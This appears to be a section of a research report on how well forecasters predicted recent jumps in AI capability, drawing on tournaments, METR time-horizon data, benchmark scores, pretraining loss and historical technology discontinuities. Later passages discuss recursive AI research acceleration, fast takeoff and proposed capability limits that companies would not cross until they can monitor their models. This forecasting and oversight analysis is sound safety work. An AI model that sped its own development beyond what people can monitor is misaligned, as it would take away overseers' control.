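An evaluator would need about 900 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of this size as a statistically significant difference between the alert bot and the market price. ForecastBench's largest entries cover more near-certain market questions than that, and the forecasts are public, so researchers could try a version of this test now. However, many of the questions concern the same events, so they provide less independent evidence. There would also be fewer changes if prices were closer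 to 0 or 1 than in this example.

For a series with no market, such as monthly unemployment, the evaluator could group questions by base rate instead. Collecting new forecasts weekly would also show whether a system's revisions are predictable and whether they come before or after the market's. A system that raised its probability of change a week before the market did, without raising as many false alarms elsewhere, would be foreseeing the change rather than reacting to news of it.

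## How well were recent jumps in AI capability forecast?

Progress in AI capability has changed speed at least once since forecasters began publishing dated predictions about it. Many of these predictions concern benchmarks, fixed sets of problems where a model's score is usually the share it solves. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. Some prominent people in the field, however, have expected AI to change work faster than it has.

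### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts were asked 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI advances that followed.

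| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But faster progress in language models could produce all four, so the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely outcome. The forecasts in the table are therefore closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

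The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Assuming a similar, moderate pace for all technologies would produce both kinds of error, but two fields are too few to confirm that the forecasters did this.

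Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters beat neither a no-change baseline nor a trend baseline. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. It probably beat the no-change baseline, though the evidence is weak, but it did not beat the trend baseline. The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so these results don't show how a trend line would have done on the AI questions alone.

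An earlier contest on Metaculus had a similar result. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, published in 2023, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

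A reader of that post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. When the survey took place, the best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier models had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. With so few problems, steady progress can look like a jump. Even so, models reached the level the experts had forecast for 2030 almost five years early.

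The panel also expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the panel's estimate for 2030 at 20%. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had solved one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, as the LessWrong user gw mentions in *gw's Shortform* (2026). A 20% forecast for 2030 is compatible with a solution in 2026, but the panel had considered a solution by 2030 unlikely.

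The panel has since raised its long-run expectations only a little. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals at nearly all desk work by 2050. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and a surprise on a benchmark may be a poor guide to AI's impact fourteen years later.

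### When would AI match the superforecasters?

The panel also forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, discussed in the previous section. Good Judgment reports that in the survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

A month earlier, three of the institute's researchers, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, had published *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They calculated that the best language model's Brier score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, leaving it 0.017 behind the superforecasters. At that rate the gap would close in about 1.1 years, so counting from October 2025 they expected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They separately estimated parity in June 2026 for dataset questions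 and August 2026 for market questions.

AI systems reached those two milestones in May and July, each about a month early. The overall estimate is harder to score because the Forecasting Research Institute based its July judgement that parity was likely on statistically indistinguishable results. A system can achieve such results before its score catches up.

The panel's question was also more demanding, since a system has to beat the superforecasters rather than match them. If a system clearly beats them in 2027, the median superforecaster's predicted date will have been about a year too late. Some panellists expected an early win but thought it would mean little because of the benchmark's design. Another thought the last improvement would be "brutally hard".

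People outside the panel also disagreed. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who extrapolate AI trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near, predicted that AI would never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Parity fits both views, so results from the next year or two will test them better.

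De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He took that back in August 2026, though he still thinks it was probably true at the time.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven, and only one had come true. The four failures were:

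- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one success was a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, which superforecasters in 2022 had considered the least likely outcome. A single correct forecast doesn't show that a bold forecaster is accurate, as was the case with the economists who correctly predicted extreme events.

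The site selects the loudest predictions, so its one-in-five record is probably worse than that of AI forecasts in general. It also treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Still, three of the four failures concern people's work, whereas the tournament's forecasters underestimated scores on tests. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI's test scores will rise while overestimating how fast it will change people's work.

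### The length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need to do it. In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the original report also noted that the rate might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which included more long tasks, made the change much clearer. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since the old set had given 109 days for the period since 2024.

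The speed-up was hard to see at first, as breaks in growth rate usually are. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows that leading models in 2025 reached the seven-month trend line one to three months early. A model three months ahead of that line has a horizon about 35% longer than the line predicts. METR's interval for GPT-5 at the time ran from about half to twice its estimate, so a 35% gap could easily have been noise.

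The choice of trend line makes a large difference to a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The forecast for a date d days later is

horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(d / doubling time)

The end of 2026 is about 400 days after the release.

| Doubling time | Models used to estimate it | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 22 hours |
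| 131 days | Since 2023 | 44 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 120 hours |

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that AI's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the forecast slightly in case the recent speed-up was real. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* raises Cotra's guess to more than 100 hours, in effect switching from the slowest trend line to the fastest.

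That one estimate was weak evidence for the switch. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included the 7 to 10 hours that the three trend lines had implied for a model released in February. Cotra also relied on other evidence. The model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents had completed some precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months.

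Other forecasters changed their minds more than once. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, because the unusually fast progress the writer had thought plausible for 2025 did not happen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) then reported that two generations of models in a row had exceeded expectations. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. These revisions at least went in both directions, unlike the steady small cuts economists make to their forecasts before a recession.

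Cotra's forecasts may be impossible to score precisely. The set of tasks was already nearly too easy in February, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that progress was getting harder to measure.

### Epoch's index and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same speed-up in four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well each predicted the following six months.

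For every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models, first released in 2024, started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores, although there was little early data. Epoch cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and therefore train models intensively.

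Forecasters could not have used the pair of lines to predict the change, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit a trend to. Recognising the change also took time. METR's report gave early signs of a faster rate in March 2025, but the clear evidence came in January and April 2026, roughly two years after the faster period began. By comparison, the NBER's slowest announcement of a turning point since 1980 came 21 months after the event.

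*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* questions whether the 2024 speed-up was real. ECI and METR's task horizon may share a measurement flaw, so their agreement may be weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems. The objection is reasonable for small changes in slope, since a unit of ability has no natural size, but it is less persuasive for a task horizon that grew from minutes to hours.

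FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, seems to show a much sharper jump. The best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. According to Aigazine, only 23% of LEAP's experts had thought AI would solve FrontierMath by 2030.

But a benchmark score can leap while ability grows steadily. A common model, similar to the one behind Epoch's mathematics index, gives the chance of solving a problem as

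P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

If all the problems were equally hard and ability rose at a constant rate from a score of 5% to one of 97.6% over 14 months, the score would be 22% after three and a half months, 59% after seven and 89% after ten and a half. The score would rise steeply in the middle even though the pace of progress never changed. Someone who extended the trend from the first three and a half months in a straight line would forecast only 72% for September 2026. Real problems vary in difficulty, which flattens the curve, so the actual rise suggests very fast progress, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the pace changed.

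### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Its loss is the average logarithmic score of its predictions on text it has not seen, and a lower loss means better predictions.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

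Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead. No published forecast of the break is known, and outsiders had no data series to forecast until the figures became public nine months after the change. OpenAI's researchers could see the change much earlier.

According to gw, public information largely explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the flat period was the unusual one, and the fall since February is partly a delayed catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they came almost three years apart. However, gw's explanation came after the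 data, and knowing about the earlier failures would not have let anyone predict when OpenAI would overcome them.

The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz also reports that the sample of test text is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came long before 2026, so it is unlikely to have caused a break in February.

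Measures of what finished models can do did not break from trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that ECI and another capability index, MCI, stayed on trend, according to a METR research note from December 5. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. That stage produced most of the gains in the years when OpenAI's loss barely moved. The turning point therefore came in 2024 for task length and in 2026 for loss, and a forecaster who tracked only one of these measures would have missed the turning point in the other.

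### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR also looked for a more recent speed-up at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had access to internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

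Another LessWrong user, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. That slope lies within METR's interval, so the two readings differ mainly in how much of the gain they treat as a single step. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the earlier pace.

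Some people expected such a change. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI speeding up its own development, and Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Most forecasters were more doubtful. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Even assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects, experts gave a median of 20.5% and superforecasters 18%. Those estimates were for a tripling, so a doubling doesn't contradict them.

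### Missed turns or a fast trend?

METR's figures allow a rough split between the two kinds of error. The GPT-4 of March 2023 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and 32 months later Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, an increase of 6.5 doublings. At one doubling every 196 days, there would have been five doublings and a horizon of about 1 hour 54 minutes. The faster growth since 2024 accounts for the other one and a half doublings. A no-change forecast made in 2023 would have been too low by a factor of 91, and a forecast using the 196-day trend by a factor of 2.8. The factor of 2.8 somewhat understates the break, because METR included the fast years when it estimated the 196-day rate, and nobody had published that rate in 2023.

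Forecasters who fell far short therefore mainly gave too little weight to a trend that was already under way. The Metaculus contest supports this, since its forecasters were underestimating benchmark results before any reasoning model existed. Forecasters also learned slowly. The institute published the results of its 2022 tournament in September 2025, and two months later its new panel made the same mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro.

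Forecasters also failed at turning points, but less badly. Those who followed the trend missed the 2024 speed-up and took one to two years to recognise it, though their forecasts remained much better throughout than forecasts of no change. They have had little chance to miss a lasting slowdown, because growth in task length has not yet slowed for long. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a return to seven-month doublings by 2027, arguing that companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. In October 2026, METR's evidence from Anthropic still pointed against this slowdown.

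## Can a discontinuity in AI capability be predicted?

Researchers needed up to two years to confirm that AI progress had sped up in 2024. Whether anyone could predict a larger change depends partly on what kind it is, because three different things can look like a sudden leap.

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year. One new model might add 30 points at once, after which progress returns to 10 points a year. This is a jump in level, and a forecaster who extends the old growth rate from the new starting point will soon be right again. The index might instead start rising by 20 points a year, with no single model standing out. This is a change in growth rate, and forecasts from the old trend get worse every month. Or the index might keep rising by 10 points a year until AI becomes good enough to do a particular job. Users then see a leap, although the index's trend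 has not changed.

A jump in level and a change in growth rate can happen together, as they seem to have done with reasoning models. However, Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate because several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the data well.

### Fifty steps in a row

Long tasks show how steady progress can look abrupt. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, divides a task into n steps and assumes that each step is necessary for success. If a model gets each step right with probability r, and its errors are unrelated, it completes the task with probability

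P = rⁿ

If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, a 50-step task succeeds 8% of the time at 95% reliability per step, 61% at 99% and 95% at 99.9%. In the table, the error rate halves from one row to the next.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps in a task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 8 |
| 4% | 13% | 17 |
| 2% | 36% | 34 |
| 1% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 138 |
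| 0.25% | 88% | 277 |

The last column doubles with every row, like the steady growth on METR's chart of task lengths. But success on the 50-step task rises from 2% to 61% when the error rate halves three times, so someone who tests only that task would probably report a breakthrough.

Users can see an even sharper change if they need high reliability. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. For a 50-step task, that requires an error rate of 0.04% per step, which is more than two halvings beyond the last row. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described such a change in January 2026, writing that the models of the previous November had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

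A forecaster who knows the error rate per step, and how fast it is falling, can predict this kind of leap while the success rate is still near zero. In practice, nobody knows exactly how many steps a task has or which ones are necessary. Agents also repair some of their own mistakes, and an agent that repairs half of them has in effect halved its error rate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

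In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, were absent in small language models and appeared in large ones. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, if a model's chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly from 50% to 90%, a score that gives credit for each digit also rises smoothly, but the chance of getting all five digits right rises from 3% to 59%.

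Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) followed five training runs and measured how well the models predicted a million pieces of text. The models often got better or worse at particular pieces quite suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) argues that such breakthroughs are frequent throughout training, but that the usual loss curve hides them because it averages everything into one number.

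A model can therefore learn particular skills suddenly while overall progress stays smooth, because many small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve. Forecasters should expect to predict a broad index more accurately than the date when one skill appears. However, both studies examine single training runs, and neither shows whether a developer could predict what the next, larger model will learn.

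### How often technologies have jumped

Past technologies offer a rough base rate for discontinuities. The research project AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in technologies from pyramids to superconductors and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to lie well outside any plausible continuation.

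The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas. They found discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 trends and of at least 100 years in 15. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the Paris Gun, which German forces used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War. Neither of the AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, had a discontinuity of even ten years, although the image recognition comparison used only two years of earlier data.

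AI Impacts treats these counts as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because its researchers picked technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps. The results also depend on how the researchers extended each trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier ships better and rises ever faster towards a particular date.

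The probability these counts imply for AI depends on whether the rate is calculated per year or per data point. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, but 1.4% of new data points produced one. For an AI measure with ten new records a year, the annual chance of a discontinuity is about 0.1% using the yearly rate and 13% using the data-point rate. The estimates differ because many of the historical trends had few data points over very long periods.

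The definition of a discontinuity fits AI badly because it requires at least ten years of progress in one step. If task length doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, so for even a moderate discontinuity, a new model would have to jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. By late 2025, the 2024 speed-up had put models only about ten months ahead of METR's long-run trend. The historical base rate of discontinuities is therefore little help in predicting changes of that size, which can still upset forecasts and plans.

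### Jumps that someone could have forecast

Some historical jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. When their range passed about 1,600 miles, the record speed for crossing the ocean rose about fourfold, because it reflected all those years of progress at once.

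Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest plane in AI Impacts' record of military crossings flew at 288 knots. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, so anyone who followed both trends could have predicted that transatlantic delivery would become many times faster once rockets had the range.

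AI research could have a similar threshold. An agent that works much faster than a person is of limited use while somebody has to check every hour of its work. If it becomes reliable enough to work alone for a week, checking no longer limits the benefit of its speed. A forecaster could prepare for this by tracking reliability and speed separately, instead of waiting to see their combined effect.

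Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee. Weight for weight, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The earlier trend gave no sign of this jump. Grace notes that physicists had only recently discovered fission, and that by the time people understood that a bomb was possible, it was already well worth a huge effort.

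Other jumps started periods of faster growth. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material appeared in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who saw only the first jump would have had to guess whether more would follow.

### How long a change stays hidden

Suppose the doubling time of task length falls from 7 months to 4. After t months, the new path is ahead of the old one by

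t/4 − t/7 = 3t/28 doublings

About 9 months after the change, the new trend is one doubling ahead of the old one. METR's interval for a single model has run from about half to twice the estimate, so a typical model released then would only just fall outside the range that the old trend allows.

Several models together give clearer evidence. The table shows how long a forecaster would have to wait for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

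| 95% range of each estimate | One new model a month | One new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Half to twice the true value | 8 months | 12 months |
| A quarter to four times the true value | 13 months | 18 months |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly, knows when the change happened and faces unrelated measurement errors, so real delays are likely to be longer. The bottom row is closer to recent conditions, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly that wide. Planned Obsolescence explains that the test set has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that human completion times for the long tasks are more often guesses.

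The analysis also introduces errors. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. In the example, a 20% cut cancels the lead that the faster path gains in three months.

The time-horizon scale can also make progress appear to change pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew by 6.5 doublings, and about three of these were in the easy range. Part of the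 speed-up may therefore be an artefact of the scale, but the growth beyond 30 minutes is harder to explain this way.

### Possible early signs

A leading indicator has to change before capability does, and forecasters have to be able to observe it. Computing power is the most visible candidate, because data centres take years to build. But a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz says that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, rather than from having more of it. Total computing power also doesn't show what developers use it for. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company restricted work on its Astra models in August. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved other work onto the free machines and made up about 85% of the drop.

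Developers know a model's training loss before they begin reinforcement learning, and Kaplan writes that they can use it to forecast the model's strength after pretraining. But what happens after pretraining can matter more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a forecast based only on loss would have missed the jump.

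Unreleased models provide the earliest direct evidence, but mostly to the companies that own them. By August 7, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plot an internal OpenAI model on their chart of training loss but exclude it from their trend lines. Even full access doesn't always settle the question. When METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence, much of the material Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it.

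Indices of capability can also differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that Anthropic's index and Epoch's differ on recent progress. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents are more likely to speed up AI research.

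AI's share of AI research is the indicator closest to that concern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of the checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

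Measures of AI use are much harder to interpret. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but an agent-workday can produce anything from a finished experiment to nothing useful. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. METR (2026) cites one source in which researchers reported productivity gains of about four times and another in which they reported two times, and notes that both sources urge great caution.

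### Could automated research break the trend?

The case for a much larger change is that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. The introduction to Ramez Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) describes a widespread belief in the field that this feedback will lead to a "fast takeoff". But new improvements may also get harder to find, so a fast takeoff depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

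The table shows three paths, and on each, task length first doubles in four months. On one path, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On another, it takes the same time, and on the last, it takes 10% longer.

| Time since the start | Each doubling 10% faster | Steady | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 times | 8 times | 7 times |
| 2 years | 415 times | 64 times | 30 times |
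| 3 years | 3.8 million times | 512 times | 107 times |

On the accelerating path, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, though real growth would hit some limit first. But after a year the three paths differ by less than a factor of two, about the measurement error for a single model. Forecasters would struggle to tell them apart, as they would with the two epidemics that looked alike on day ten, only one of which was going to peak.

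Critics of the argument point first to bottlenecks. If AI does a share a of research work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Even if AI did half the work instantly, research would only double in speed, and a tenfold gain would require AI to do 90% of it instantly. In its September report, OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and computing power to limit progress too. It also says that the overall pace probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. However, the formula leaves out the benefit of using cheap AI labour to try ideas that researchers would otherwise have skipped.

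Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take automated AI research seriously but doubt the model of progress behind most forecasts of it. They argue that most evaluations use tasks whose results are easy to check. AI has improved quickly on these tasks, and they argue that the gap between them and open-ended tasks is growing. In their own test, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

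METR's November tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

These results describe what models could do in 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve. Their distinction also implies that part of AI research could be automated. Anyone can check whether a new training method lowers the loss or makes a program run faster, so AI could speed up that work even if it remained poor at choosing research questions.

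*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside the companies. An estimate based on capability scores gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September, at a success rate of 80%. Naam calculates that this is 133 times as long as OpenAI's agents managed on real research tasks, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes. The horizon on these tasks also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

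The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because no agent could reach the 80% standard if more than a fifth of the requests were impossible. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies that published data. But impossible requests alone would not explain why the same measure grew slowly.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is the best evidence that AI is already changing the trend. A takeoff would require further increases in the growth rate, and a single doubling fits the slowing path in the table as well as the accelerating one.

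### Probabilities for several paths

Forecasters can't predict the date of a discontinuity with much confidence, but they can estimate how likely each kind of growth is. *METR Time Horizons* shows three possible paths, in which the time horizon doubles every 7 months, every 3.5 months, or at the faster rate before returning to the slower one. If forecasters assign a probability to each path, others can score the forecast and they can update it themselves.

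Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to doublings every 7 months, 50% to every 4 months and 20% to every 2 months. After a year, task length would have grown by a factor of 3.3, 8 or 64. If the best estimate of actual growth is then a factor of 16, with a 95% range of 4 to 64, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to 6%, 86% and 8%. Publishing only the middle path would have hidden the 20% chance of 64-fold growth, the outcome that needs the most preparation.

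Such a forecast is more useful if people decide in advance what they will do when certain results appear. Pachocki proposes that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and that each company promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. These limits work even if the forecast of when companies will reach them is wrong.

A trigger that detects a change sooner usually also gives more false alarms. Suppose one new model appears each month, with the wider measurement error above, and the trigger is a time horizon four times what the 7-month trend predicts. If the trend hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is 24% a year. If the doubling time has fallen to 4 months, the trigger will typically go off about 9 months after the change. Requiring two such results in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to under 1% a year but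 increases the typical delay to about 18 months.

A trigger can also fail because companies respond to it. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Limits on loss would therefore have to come with limits on what finished models can do, including models that companies use only internally.
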